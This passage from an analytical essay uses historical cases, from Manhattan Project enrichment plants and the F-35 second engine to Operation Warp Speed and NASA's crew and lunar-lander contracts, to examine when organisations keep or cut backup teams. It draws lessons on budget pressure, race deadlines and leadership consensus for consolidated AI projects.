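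| Method | May 1942 | Summer 1945 | End of 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Recommended for production planning | No Army support since January 1944 | Not in use |
| Gaseous diffusion | Recommended for production planning | Middle stage, at K-25 | Main method |
| Electromagnetic | Recommended for production planning | Final stage, at Y-12 | Mostly shut down |
| Thermal diffusion | Navy research, outside S-1 | First stage, at S-50 | Shut down |

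### What closed the plants after the war

Japan announced its surrender in mid-August 1945. Later that month Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, approved a plan to shrink the project, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan District in Peacetime*. Groves shut S-50 on 9 September. By 22 September he had also stopped the Alpha tracks, the groups of machines at Y-12 that did the first stage of its enrichment. The Beta tracks, which did the final stage, kept running into 1946. By the end of that year, most of Y-12's separation machines had shut down and more than 20,000 jobs had been lost, according to the National Park Service.

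K-25 cost one twentieth as much to run as Y-12. The comparison is not quite fair because Y-12 produced a much purer product, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't matter.

Budget pressure may explain the closures. According to the Department of Energy, Groves wanted "efficiency and economy" after the war, and one of his first decisions was to close what the department calls marginal operations. But a general shortage of money should have slowed all enrichment, and Groves kept building K-27, a second large gaseous diffusion plant, which was 80% complete at the end of September 1945 and opened in January 1946. A shortage should also have left the closed methods a chance to return when funding recovered. The government built large new enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio in the 1950s, but both used gaseous diffusion.

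The end of the wartime deadline better explains the closures, at least that of S-50. Groves had built the plant to save time, and during the war a week saved could justify its inefficiency. After the surrender, the loss from delay in the earlier calculation became very small, so there was little reason left to fund every approach at once.

The order of the closures also suggests that gaseous diffusion had become the better method. S-50 closed as K-25 began to supply richer material than thermal diffusion could, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 makes first radical changes*. The Alpha tracks closed when K-25 could feed the Beta tracks directly. The Beta tracks lasted longer because gaseous diffusion could not yet replace them in 1945. The Complex's *Still more radical changes at Y-12* recounts that by February 1946, with K-25 and K-27 fully running, managers could see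 that it probably would.

These explanations are hard to separate because the last part of K-25 started up on 15 August 1945, the same week as the surrender. The best evidence would be an earlier plan. If Groves already intended to close the Alpha tracks once K-25 was complete, technical superiority would explain the decision whether or not the war had ended. An order to save a fixed sum would point to budget pressure instead. Without either document, the most plausible reading is that technical superiority determined which plants closed and peace made them close sooner, since even a well-funded project would have had little reason to keep paying for the Alpha tracks.

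This makes the 1945 closures weak evidence that budget pressure ends useful second routes, but they do show a cheaper way to keep one. Groves first put the Alpha tracks on standby, which removed most of their running costs while leaving the machines in place. The standby didn't last, since planning to dismantle the tracks for their silver began almost immediately. An AI project could put a second team on standby by saving its model and code, but the chips would go to other work and the researchers would probably leave.

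### The laser and the centrifuge

The centrifuge came back because engineers elsewhere solved the problems that Westinghouse could not. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, helped develop a light, durable machine that spun on the tip of a needle. He rebuilt it at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. According to Waters, American contractors then increased the output of each machine a hundredfold in less than ten years. In 1977 President Carter decided to build a large centrifuge plant at Piketon, Ohio.

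The centrifuge soon had a rival, atomic vapor laser isotope separation. This process vaporises uranium and uses lasers to charge only the uranium-235 atoms, so that an electric field can collect them. In the early 1980s the Department of Energy chose it over two other new methods. *Laser separation of uranium chosen for scaleup*, a trade journal report of that choice, describes a plan to keep developing centrifuges as well and compare the best of them with the laser in about 1990. The department chose the laser over the centrifuge in 1985, about five years early.

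Demand had fallen well short of what the plant's planners expected. In *Statement of David L. Bodde*, Bodde (1985) told Congress on behalf of the Congressional Budget Office that the four main suppliers could produce 42 million separative work units a year, but customers had wanted fewer than 18 million in 1983. A separative work unit measures the effort needed to enrich uranium. Congress wanted to reduce the federal deficit but also to stay competitive in this market. Bodde's figures comparing the options came from the board that advised the department on its choice. They are in 1986 dollars, and those for the laser and centrifuge programmes include the cost of running the old diffusion plants in the meantime.

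| | Advanced centrifuge | Laser | Existing diffusion plants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investment, 1985–2000 | $6.2 billion | $3.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cost per unit of output | $47 | $39 | $58–69 |
| Programme spending, 1985–1990 | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Programme spending, 1985–2000 | $21.7 billion | $21.9 billion | $20.1 billion |

Over the whole period, the centrifuge and laser programmes would have cost almost the same, but the centrifuge needed $1.4 billion more by 1990, while most of the laser's construction spending would come in the early 1990s. The laser therefore had an advantage beyond its lower unit cost, because a government trying to reduce its deficit could postpone most of the spending and still promise a modern plant.

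Bodde rightly left out of the comparison the $2.3 billion the department had already spent on the centrifuge plant, because closing the plant could not recover the money. Congress's auditors had questioned the plant's $7 billion justification in 1982, before the laser won, in GAO's *Issues Concerning The Department Of Energy's Justification For Building The Gas Centrifuge*.

After 1985 the laser was the only advanced enrichment method the government still funded. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1991) reported that independent experts expected the laser demonstration to succeed, but that it would not supply all the cost information the Department of Energy needed. The government then transferred its enrichment business to USEC and privatised the company in 1998. Less than a year later, USEC (1999) announced that it was suspending the laser programme. The latest tests had revealed problems that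 would take at least another year to solve and would push the cost of a plant above the previous estimate of $2.5 billion. USEC considered the likely return too low for the risk and began to look again at centrifuges, and also at a different laser process.

### A costly cut, or hindsight?

It oversimplifies the decision to say that the government closed the method that worked, centrifuges, and kept the one that didn't, lasers, but some evidence for that view was available in 1985. Urenco, a European company, was already selling enrichment from centrifuges at about $90 a unit, when the American price was $135. The department had installed more than 1,300 centrifuges at Piketon, according to *Gas Centrifuge*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The laser's cost estimate was based on much less operating experience, but the comparison gave each method a single figure per unit,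 which made the estimates look equally reliable.

But the department had good reasons to stop building the plant. The world had too much enrichment capacity, and existing suppliers had a strong incentive to cut prices to keep their customers, so the plant could have lost money even if its centrifuges worked perfectly.

A narrower criticism is that the department should have stopped the plant and kept the research. Bodde's figures allow a rough test. If the laser had failed, the choice would have been between a centrifuge plant and the old diffusion plants. At full output, the centrifuges would have cost about $360 million to $490 million a year less to run, saving $9 billion to $12 billion over 25 years. Building the plant would have cost another $5.4 billion, leaving a net gain of about $3.6 billion to $6.9 billion. The research cost $0.8 billion. Under the backup rule, the research was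 worth continuing if the chance that the laser would fail and the centrifuge would then succeed was above 12% at the higher gain, or 22% at the lower one.

Those odds don't seem demanding, even for a laser process that nobody had used commercially, but the calculation ignores interest, and the construction bills come years before most of the savings. At 4% a year after inflation, which Bodde considered close to the government's normal borrowing cost, the gain falls to between $0.2 billion and $2.3 billion. At the higher figure, the chance of success would have to be about 35%, and at the lower one even certain success would not be enough. Both calculations also assume the plant could sell everything it produced.

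Given what the department knew at the time, ending the research was therefore a closer call than it looks now. A smaller effort, enough to keep some machines running and some engineers employed, would have passed the test more easily. Restarting later was slow. USEC revived the technology in 1999 and applied for a licence for a commercial plant, but its pilot machines did not start operating until March 2010. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2014 without building the plant, and in 2015 the Department of Energy cut the programme's funding by 60% (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *American Centrifuge Project shuts down*, 2016). Smaller-scale work has since resumed at the site, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised a demonstration for a more highly enriched fuel (WISE Uranium Project, *Centrus Portsmouth "American Centrifuge Plant" project, USA*).

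The commercial failure has two possible explanations. The United States may have lost hard-to-replace skills and suppliers because of the fourteen-year gap, or the market may have been so poor that an American centrifuge plant would have struggled anyway. Both are probably partly true, and it is unclear from this case how much the gap mattered.

The laser also may not have failed in the sense the calculation assumes. Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS* quotes Bruce Warner, who led the programme at the Livermore laboratory, as saying there were "no show stoppers". He had an obvious interest in saying so. But USEC was having financial and market problems during its first nine months as a private company, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and a richer owner might have paid for another year of tests. Budget pressure may therefore have helped to end both routes,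 the centrifuge in 1985 because large bills were close and the laser in 1999 because they had already arrived.

### Two engines for one fighter

The F-35 was meant to make up most of the American fighter fleet, with a single engine in each aircraft. Pratt & Whitney was developing the main engine, the F135. In its 1996 budget legislation, Congress told the Pentagon to provide for competition, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce later developed an alternative, the F136, for the same aircraft. Neither supplier could completely replace the other, since Pratt & Whitney also supplied common parts such as the lift system for the vertical-landing version. But both could supply the engine itself, so they are a much closer parallel to two AI teams than the enrichment plants are.

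The Pentagon included the F136 in its budgets for a decade. Its advisers reviewed the programme in 1998 and 2002 and recommended continuing both times, mainly because competition would make contractors more responsive and protect the fleet's readiness. They expected only marginal savings and did not consider whether the armed services could afford the engine. In August 2005 the Pentagon awarded a $2.1 billion contract to develop it further. In its next budget proposal, for 2007, it asked to cancel the engine.

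Congress refused. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* records that Congress funded the engine every year from 2007 to 2010 over the objections of two administrations. Congress did not fund it for 2011. The Pentagon ordered General Electric and Rolls-Royce to stop work in March 2011 and terminated their contract on 25 April. The companies continued with their own money until December, then gave up.

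The Pentagon argued in part that development of the main engine, the F135, was going well enough that the government no longer needed a backup in case it failed. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that by early 2010 the F135 had completed 13,000 of a planned 14,700 hours of testing, while the second engine, the F136, had completed 50 hours. He added that there was no reason to expect the F136 to avoid the development problems of the F135. But the F135 had been less certain to succeed than the 2007 proposal implied. Its turbine blades failed during ground tests in August 2007 and February 2008, and the resulting delays may have contributed to a cost overrun of up to $850 million.

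Supporters argued that even if the F135 worked, a rival would force Pratt & Whitney to charge less and respond faster, and a fault in one engine would not ground the whole fleet. In 2007, three official studies used the same data to estimate how much competition would have to save to pay for itself, and their results differed widely.

*Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2007) gives the most favourable estimate, which came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A second engine would cost an extra $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, and savings of 10.3% to 12.3% would recover that. Past engine competitions had saved up to 20% over an engine's life. The Pentagon's cost analysts put the required saving at 21.1%, or 25.6% after adjusting for costs coming before savings. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, estimated that the saving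 on purchases would have to reach an "unrealistic" 40%, whereas past competitions had averaged 14.6%.

Much of this disagreement was about maintenance. When the institute assumed that the engine makers would also compete for maintenance work, its estimate of the required saving fell from 40% to 18%. Including maintenance was reasonable, since running and maintaining equipment usually accounts for most of its lifetime cost. But the Pentagon had rarely combined purchases and maintenance in one competition, so there was little evidence on whether the savings would appear.

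The Pentagon's later analyses were more favourable to the second engine, but its decision did not change. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011), the Pentagon's 2007 study slightly favoured a single supplier, while a limited update in 2009 slightly favoured competition. By then the government had already paid for much of the F136's development, so finishing it would cost less. In February 2010 Pentagon officials told Congress that competition would roughly break even, but they still saw no compelling business case for it. They said getting the engine ready to compete would cost $2.9 billion through 2016.

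That last figure became the Pentagon's main public argument. According to GAO, it was only a projection of near-term spending, and the Pentagon had not fully compared costs and benefits since 2007. The figure might also have been too high, because General Electric and Rolls-Royce had offered to pay for development in 2011 and 2012. GAO's Sullivan told Congress that the need to fund more immediate priorities had driven the original decision.

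In effect, GAO helped the engine's supporters, because its estimate gave them their best numbers. The Pentagon had a fair reply from Ashton Carter, its head of acquisition, who said that it had been unable to substantiate "those hypothesized savings", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Maintains Value in Alternate Engine*. There is some evidence that competition lowered prices while it lasted. Late in 2010 Pratt & Whitney agreed to a fixed-price contract for its fourth batch of engines, reportedly 16% below the price of the third. But prices often fall as a factory gains experience, so competition explains only part of the drop, if any.

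Later experience with the single engine has not settled the argument. In January 2012 the Congressional Research Service reported no engine fault serious enough to threaten the fleet, and saw no way to calculate the chance of one. In June 2014 an F-35's engine caught fire as the aircraft prepared to take off in Florida, and the US military grounded the fleet for part of July. Supporters of the F136 had warned of this kind of grounding, and with two engines in service some aircraft could presumably have kept flying. But losing the use of a new aircraft for a few weeks in peacetime would not by itself justify spending several billion dollars on a second engine. The savings from competition are also unknown, because nobody can observe what Pratt & Whitney would have charged if it had had a competitor.

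### How a yearly budget treats a second team

Michael Donley, the Air Force secretary, described the second engine in 2010 as a choice between "firm costs" and "soft savings". Most second teams present the same choice in a budget, because their cost is certain and due this year, while their benefit depends on a failure that may never happen or on savings that will mostly arrive after the people deciding have left. Sullivan noted that much of the F136's expected saving would not appear for decades.

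This spending also takes money from things other people want. The F-35's programme manager warned that paying for the second engine from the existing budget would mean 50 to 80 fewer aircraft over five years. General James Cartwright, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the same money would buy 100 more Predator drones, which commanders in Afghanistan badly wanted. Every commander who would have received a drone or an aircraft had a reason to oppose the engine, while the pilots who might one day have been grounded without it did not know they would be affected.

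A good year for the front-runner makes this worse, because the backup rule then assigns less value to the second team. But some faults appear only after years of use, and early tests reveal little about them. If leaders treat every quiet year as evidence that the risk has gone, they will cut the second team before the failures it was meant to cover have had time to appear.

The F136's supporters had to win funding in every annual budget, and a single loss could end the programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second team has an 80% chance of surviving each budget and that the years are independent. Its chance of surviving five budgets is 33%. Even at 90% a year, its chance of surviving ten is only 35%. Closing a team is also hard to reverse once the staff have left and someone else has the equipment. After the Pentagon terminated the F136, it ordered the companies to hand over the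 engines and tools, and in 2011 the House of Representatives tried to require their preservation in case the programme restarted.

As a second team's project nears completion, less money remains to be spent, so the case for finishing it can improve even while the front-runner is doing well. That seems to have happened to the F136 between 2007 and 2009. It did not save the engine, because the remaining $2.9 billion was still new money and the savings were still in the future. AI teams that rely on large training runs may benefit less from nearing completion. If each generation of models costs more than the last, a second team that has just finished one run faces a larger bill for the next.

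Congress tried to guarantee funding for the F136. A law of January 2008 required the Pentagon to spend enough each year to continue developing and buying two engine options. The Pentagon still requested no money for the second engine, so Congress had to add it. A 2006 international agreement also named both engines, but the Pentagon considered its commitments under that agreement subject to the availability of funds. The F136 therefore depended on Congress continuing to vote for the money, which it stopped doing in 2011.

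A sponsor could have fewer chances to cut a team if it paid for several years in advance. The countries behind the European Future AI Initiative are considering a five-year commitment of compute to their laboratory, and a consolidated project could make a similar commitment to its second team. The project would also have to prevent managers from moving the compute during that period. Otherwise they could reconsider the second team every quarter, and if each review carried a 5% risk of closure, the team would have a 36% chance of lasting five years.

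## Deadlines and rivals: when a race adds teams and when it removes them

The managers who closed the enrichment plants in 1945 and cancelled the second fighter engine in 2011 were not racing a rival. A race strengthens the case for a second team because delay does more harm, which gives the project more reason to run two teams at once instead of waiting to see whether the first one fails. But a race also weakens the case, because the project needs its scarcest resources sooner and anything it gives the second team slows the front-runner. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on whether the project can buy more of those resources before the deadline.

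Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI project expects a rival to finish in 15 months and that coming second is worth nothing. A team with all the project's compute takes 12 months and has a 0.7 chance of success. A team with half the compute has the same chance but takes 20 months. Without a rival, the leaders might well split the compute between two independent teams, because the chance that at least one succeeds would be 0.91. With the rival, both teams would finish too late, so the leaders should give all the compute to one team.

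Now suppose the project can double its compute by renting more. Both teams can work at full speed, and the chance of beating the rival rises from 0.7 to 0.91. But the extra compute has to arrive within three months, since a team that starts later will finish after the rival.

More of the scarce resource is often available at a higher price. In the earlier example of starting a second team late, running both teams at once was better if the loss from delay exceeded 20. If a race doubles the price of the second team, that threshold rises to 40. So a race that doubles both the loss from delay and the price of the second team doesn't change which option is better.

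### Los Alamos in 1944

The wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos had two ways of setting off a nuclear explosion. The gun method fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, so that together they were large enough to explode. Implosion used ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of material from all sides. The laboratory's deadline for a bomb design was the date when the factories would have delivered enough uranium or plutonium.

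For its first six months, Los Alamos organised its weapons engineering around the gun design and treated implosion as a "standby", according to *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official record, written just after the war. One small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer worked on implosion. It fired its first shots at Los Alamos on 4 July 1943, using TNT packed around hollow steel cylinders. Although the group pursued a parallel route, it was hardly a parallel team, because it belonged to a division whose main job was the gun.

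Implosion gained support in the autumn of 1943, after a visit from the mathematician John von Neumann. Calculations suggested that a large explosive charge would compress the material as well as bring it together much faster than a gun could. On 28 October the laboratory's governing board decided to strengthen the work on implosion. The board seems to have acted on this technical promise more than on any change in the race. Its decision took months to have much effect, because the engineers and workshops were set up for the gun and, as Hawkins and colleagues put it, "could not be redirected overnight". By the end of the year implosion had the same priority as the gun, but its new explosives-casting plant was not working steadily until August 1944.

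By then the gun design had failed for plutonium. The first plutonium from a reactor contained more plutonium-240 than earlier samples had. This isotope gives off neutrons spontaneously, which would have started the chain reaction before a gun could bring the two pieces of plutonium together. The laboratory's gun was already designed to fire at about 3,000 feet per second, close to the limit for standard guns. Removing the isotope would have taken another large separation plant, which nobody could build in time. On 17 July 1944 the project stopped work on the plutonium gun, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

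Without implosion, the project would have had no use for its plutonium. At Hanford, in Washington state, the first production reactor and the first chemical separation plant were almost complete, and a second reactor was half built. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, the project could expect uranium alone to provide one gun-type bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. Using implosion, the project tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped another on Nagasaki on 9 August, three days after the uranium bomb hit Hiroshima.

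But the standby was far from ready when the laboratory turned to it. According to Hawkins and colleagues, no experimental result in July 1944 gave good reason to believe that a plutonium bomb was possible. The earlier work had produced test sites, ways of photographing and timing an implosion, and people who had spent a year learning about explosives. The first successful test came 364 days after the laboratory gave up on the plutonium gun. If the laboratory had waited for the gun to fail before starting work on implosion, the test would probably have come well after the end of the war, though the first year's work was slow and a rushed team might have done it faster.

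In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised most of the laboratory around implosion. He created two divisions, one to study how an implosion behaved and the other to develop the explosives, and filled them with groups from the experimental physics and ordnance divisions. Several other lines of work lost people or importance:

- The end of the plutonium gun released chemists and physicists. The gun had required extraordinarily pure plutonium, with less than one part per million of some light elements, and implosion did not.
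- Work on the uranium gun continued, but the laboratory consolidated it in a single group.
- The laboratory had been preparing to make liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, for a possible hydrogen bomb. It suspended that work in September and gave the staff other jobs.
- Theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb went on at low priority in a new division under Enrico Fermi.

The implosion work had already lost one of its leading theorists to the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller ran the implosion theory group until June 1944, when he left to lead a separate group and Rudolf Peierls replaced him. *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (Meade, 2018) records that Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, later called this "quite a blow" because few people were qualified to do the work. Bethe was complaining about a colleague who would not do as he was asked, so his account is not neutral. But it illustrates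 a drawback of keeping a side project, which may attract the people the main project can least replace.

Work on the uranium gun continued with one group because the design was comparatively easy. The laboratory had already solved the main problems while developing the higher-velocity plutonium gun, and the engineers were confident enough not to test the finished bomb before its use. The uranium gun also did not compete with implosion for the scarcest material, since it used uranium and the implosion bomb used plutonium. After August 1944 the project therefore had two routes to a bomb, and either could have succeeded without the other.

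The laboratory also found more people, partly through recruiting drives at the project's other sites. In November 1944 Oppenheimer began arranging help from a rocket team at the California Institute of Technology, which was finishing its research and had its own workshops, test ranges and purchasing staff. But hiring was slow and unreliable. Los Alamos was short of housing, and a third of the 219 machinists the laboratory recruited in November and December had left by January.

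When the managers reorganised in August 1944, they even asked Fermi's division to examine an unlikely third way of setting off plutonium, in case implosion failed. As the deadline approached, they began to cut alternatives. At the end of February 1945, with the test planned for July, they chose one implosion design and put all further work into it. It used explosive "lenses", charges shaped to turn several blasts into one wave closing in on the centre. In April they dropped the remaining alternatives at Los Alamos for lack of time, and the California team took over a standby implosion programme. By May so many supply orders carried the highest urgency rating that the purchasing office had to divide that rating into three.

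So the same managers responded to one deadline by adding routes when it was a year away and removing them when it was five months away. In August 1944 a new team or method still had time to contribute. By February a new recruit would barely have settled in before the test, and the laboratory was already waiting for the moulds it needed to cast the lenses. Even then it did not drop its backup entirely, because it could hand that work to people elsewhere.

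### Six vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced on 15 May 2020, aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. It was a partnership between the health and defence departments, and the companies it supported developed the vaccines. The race was against a disease that had killed about 449,000 people in the United States by early February 2021, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

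Companies normally wait to see whether one stage of vaccine testing has worked before paying for the next, because each stage costs more than the last. Operation Warp Speed paid to overlap the stages, and some companies began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. If a trial had failed, the government would have paid for doses it had to throw away.

The programme also backed several kinds of vaccine in case one had problems with safety, effectiveness or manufacturing. All six candidates it publicly supported prepare the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, in one of three ways. An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making the protein. A viral-vector vaccine delivers the instructions inside a harmless virus. A protein vaccine contains the spike protein itself, with an added ingredient to strengthen the immune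 response. No licensed vaccine had used either of the first two methods, but both were expected to be quick, while the third was proven.

| Developer | Type | Position in January 2021 | Later in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | Authorised in December 2020 | In wide use |
| Moderna | mRNA | Authorised in December 2020 | In wide use |
| Janssen | Viral vector | In final-stage trials | Authorised in February 2021, withdrawn in 2023 |
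| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | In final-stage trials | Never authorised |
| Novavax | Protein | In final-stage trials | Authorised in July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Not yet in final-stage trials | Never authorised |

These six candidates were less independent than their use of three methods suggests, because all of them would have failed if an immune response to the spike protein had not protected people. Targeting that protein was still reasonable, since researchers had good evidence for it.

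The deadline also limited which candidates could enter. The programme wanted vaccines that could start large trials between July and November 2020, from makers who could produce more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. A slower but better vaccine would have had little chance. Officials had first planned to include a fourth type, which uses a weakened virus that can still reproduce, but none of the six was of that type. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* records that a candidate from Merck and IAVI, a non-profit research organisation, also received federal money. That candidate was of the fourth type, but Merck gave it up in January 2021 because the immune response in early trials was weak.

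Some contracts covered research and trials, some paid to expand factories, and some were advance orders. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but in July 2020 it accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, with payment depending on authorisation and delivery. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. That was a lot to spend when most candidates might fail, but it was less than 1% of the $2 trillion or more that Congress provided in a single relief law in March 2020. Because delay was so expensive, even a candidate with a modest chance of arriving first was worth funding.

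Funding could not end every shortage immediately. One manufacturer told GAO that it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week. Suitably equipped factories and people trained to run them were also scarce. The government tried to increase the programme's supply rather than drop the weaker candidates and give their supplies to the leaders. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and officials helped companies find manufacturing partners and obtain visas for technicians. The Defense Production Act let the departments put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders, which redirected existing material to the programme but did not create more of it.

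This only partly worked. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about 32% of what the two authorised suppliers had promised by the end of March. Supplies were short enough that dropping one candidate might have helped the others, at least those that used the same materials or factories.

Emergent BioSolutions was making ingredients for both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines at its Baltimore factory. In early 2021, AstraZeneca material contaminated the Janssen vaccine and ruined as many as 15 million doses' worth. The government then separated the two projects by putting Janssen's parent company, Johnson & Johnson, in charge of the plant and moving AstraZeneca's production out. Two other vaccines were already in use, so losing some of AstraZeneca's American capacity did the country little harm.

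After the first authorisations, the leaders received most of the new orders. By February 2021 the government had ordered 600 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna, enough to give 300 million people two doses each. It did not immediately cancel the other programmes, which proved useful in the following months. In April regulators paused the Janssen vaccine for ten days while they examined rare blood clots, and vaccination continued with the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. But the slower companies had a much smaller market. When regulators authorised the Novavax vaccine in July 2022, the government bought 3.2 million doses, compared with the 100 million it had ordered two years earlier.

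Warp Speed is good evidence that a race can add teams when money can buy more capacity, but weaker evidence about teams inside one organisation. The six developers had their own staff, owners and factories, and several would have continued without American money. As their shared customer, the government could end a contract, but it could not reassign Moderna's scientists to Pfizer.

### Two spacecraft for astronauts

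NASA's Commercial Crew programme had a softer deadline. The Space Shuttle stopped flying in 2011, and the United States then had to pay Russia to take its astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA wanted American companies to take over and hoped to keep at least two competing. For 2012 Congress gave the programme $406 million, less than half the $850 million NASA had requested. That spring a House committee told NASA to choose a single company immediately. NASA and the committee's leaders compromised on two full awards and one partial award for the next stage.

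In September 2014 NASA chose Boeing and SpaceX to finish the job, offering Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion to meet the same requirements. The NASA official who made the choice considered Boeing's proposal the strongest, and Boeing had decades of experience in human spaceflight. If NASA could have kept only one supplier and had judged mainly on technical strength, it would probably have chosen Boeing.

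SpaceX flew a crew first, carrying two astronauts to the space station in May 2020. Boeing's capsule had failed to reach the station on an uncrewed test in December 2019, and it did not carry a crew until June 2024. On that flight, thrusters failed and helium leaked on the way to the station, so NASA sent the capsule home empty and brought its two astronauts back on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. If NASA had hired only Boeing, it would have depended on Russian flights for at least four more years, including the first two years of the full-scale war in Ukraine.

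This is a clear example of a second team being useful, but the race may have had little to do with its survival. NASA had wanted competition from the start, for lower prices as well as for safety. SpaceX was also much cheaper than Boeing, so dropping it would have saved less. Urgency made a backup more attractive, especially after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. But urgency also let supporters of a single supplier argue that NASA was delaying all the companies by spreading too little money over too many of them.

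Fixed-price contracts with both suppliers made it easier for NASA to keep the slower one, Boeing. Boeing, not NASA, paid for most of its overruns and recorded losses of about $2 billion. Even so, in November 2025 NASA reduced Boeing's guaranteed missions from six to four and decided that the next would carry only cargo.

### One lunar lander, then two

NASA's lunar lander programme shows both effects of a race. In March 2019 the White House told NASA to return astronauts to the Moon by 2024, four years earlier than planned. In April 2020 NASA paid three groups, led by Blue Origin, Dynetics and SpaceX, to start designing landers. It intended to choose two for development, but Congress provided $850 million for 2021, about a quarter of what NASA had requested.

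In April 2021 NASA chose only SpaceX, for $2.89 billion, and cited a lack of money as a reason for not making a second award. SpaceX had submitted the lowest price and the highest-rated management plan, but NASA still had to ask it to rearrange its payments to fit the yearly budgets. Blue Origin, which had bid about $6 billion, and Dynetics protested. Congress's auditors rejected the protests that July, and Blue Origin later lost in court.

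The tight deadline probably made a second lander harder to afford. Developing Blue Origin's lander by 2024 would have cost roughly $2 billion a year for three years. When NASA added Blue Origin in May 2023, it agreed to pay $3.4 billion for a landing then planned for 2029, or a little under $600 million a year. The company said it would contribute more than $3.4 billion of its own money. The second team therefore returned when the schedule was longer and Blue Origin was willing to pay much of the cost. Members of Congress had also pressed for a second lander after the 2021 decision.

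Concern about China then gave the second team a larger role. China plans to land astronauts by 2030. In October 2025 Sean Duffy, NASA's acting administrator, said that SpaceX was behind schedule and that he would open the contract for the first landing to other companies, including Blue Origin. SpaceX's design depends on refuelling a very large spacecraft in orbit, which nobody had done. SpaceX and Blue Origin both gave NASA plans for reaching the Moon sooner.

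In February 2026 NASA changed Artemis III from the first landing to a 2027 test in Earth orbit with one or both companies' landers. It moved the landing to a later mission in 2028. As of December 2026 neither lander has carried astronauts to the Moon. The orbital test gives NASA a chance to see the landers work before choosing one for the landing, much like the prototypes in Nelson's fighter example. It also delays the point when a small remaining budget or a very close deadline might force NASA to concentrate on one company.

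In 2021 NASA had a demanding deadline but still cut its teams from three to one, because Congress had fixed its spending for that year. In 2025 it had a visible rival and turned towards its second team, Blue Origin. By then Blue Origin had worked under contract for two years, so reopening the competition was much cheaper than starting it. If NASA had kept SpaceX as its only supplier until 2025, a new company would have had little chance of being ready before 2030.

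### When nobody else has any to sell

Los Alamos and the lunar lander are the best evidence for the mechanism, because in each case the same organisation added teams or routes under some conditions and removed them under others. The timing at Los Alamos and the budgets at NASA fit the explanation fairly well. Warp Speed supports only half of it, because the government expanded capacity and kept all six candidates, and we can't tell what it would have done if expansion had been impossible. Commercial Crew is consistent with the mechanism but adds little support, since NASA had other good reasons to want two suppliers.

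All of these organisations could get more capacity from outside. Los Alamos brought in a team from California, the vaccine programme took supplies and factory space from other customers, and NASA hired companies that already had engineers, rockets and wealthy owners. A consolidated AI project that held most of a country's scarce compute would have few such options. There might be no large company left to rent from, and new data centres need chips, buildings and electricity, which could take longer to obtain than the race would last. The leaders would then have to divide a fixed supply even if their budget were unlimited, as in the first part of the example with the 15-month rival.

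If the project also used its compute to serve customers, it could move those chips to the second team before taking any from the front-runner. It would lose revenue and annoy the customers, but Warp Speed did something similar when it put vaccine makers ahead of other buyers. How much this would help depends on how many chips are serving customers when the race becomes close. Once those chips have been reassigned, the second team's compute is the next largest reserve the leaders can give to the front-runner.

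## Leadership consensus: how agreement at the top ends a second team

A project's leaders may close a second team because they agree that its approach is wrong, even if the project has enough compute for both teams and no rival close behind. Under the backup rule, this consensus makes the second team look worthless, whereas a tight budget makes it too expensive. In the earlier example, success is worth 100 and the front-runner has a 0.7 chance of succeeding. If the leaders think the second team would succeed half the time after the front-runner failed, they value it at 15. If they think it would succeed one time in twenty, they value it at 1.5 and would close it even if it cost only 2.

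Leaders may cite cost in both situations, but their response to an offer of outside money helps to tell the two apart. Leaders who are only short of funds should welcome the offer, while those who think the second team is wrong have less reason to, because they would rather have its researchers working for the front-runner.

### How a judgement confirms itself

Consensus can start with a fair comparison. The front-runner's model does better on the project's main tests, and the leadership writes into its annual plan that the front-runner's approach is the right one. It then allocates compute and promotes people according to the plan. Ambitious researchers on the second team notice and ask to transfer. Those who remain train smaller models with less experienced colleagues, and their results get worse. A year later the leadership compares the teams again and takes these worse results, which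 the plan helped cause, as evidence that it was right.

This sequence doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith, and the original judgement may have been correct. But the second comparison is much weaker evidence than the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fully funded team meets its yearly milestone 80% of the time if its approach is sound and 30% of the time if it isn't. Leaders who start at 50% confidence in the approach should drop to 22% after one missed milestone. Now suppose the team has lost so many people and chips that it would meet the milestone only 35% of the time with a sound approach and 25% with an unsound one. Leaders should then drop only to 46% after one miss and 43% after a second. If they forget about the cuts, they will drop to 22% after the first miss and below 8% after the second.

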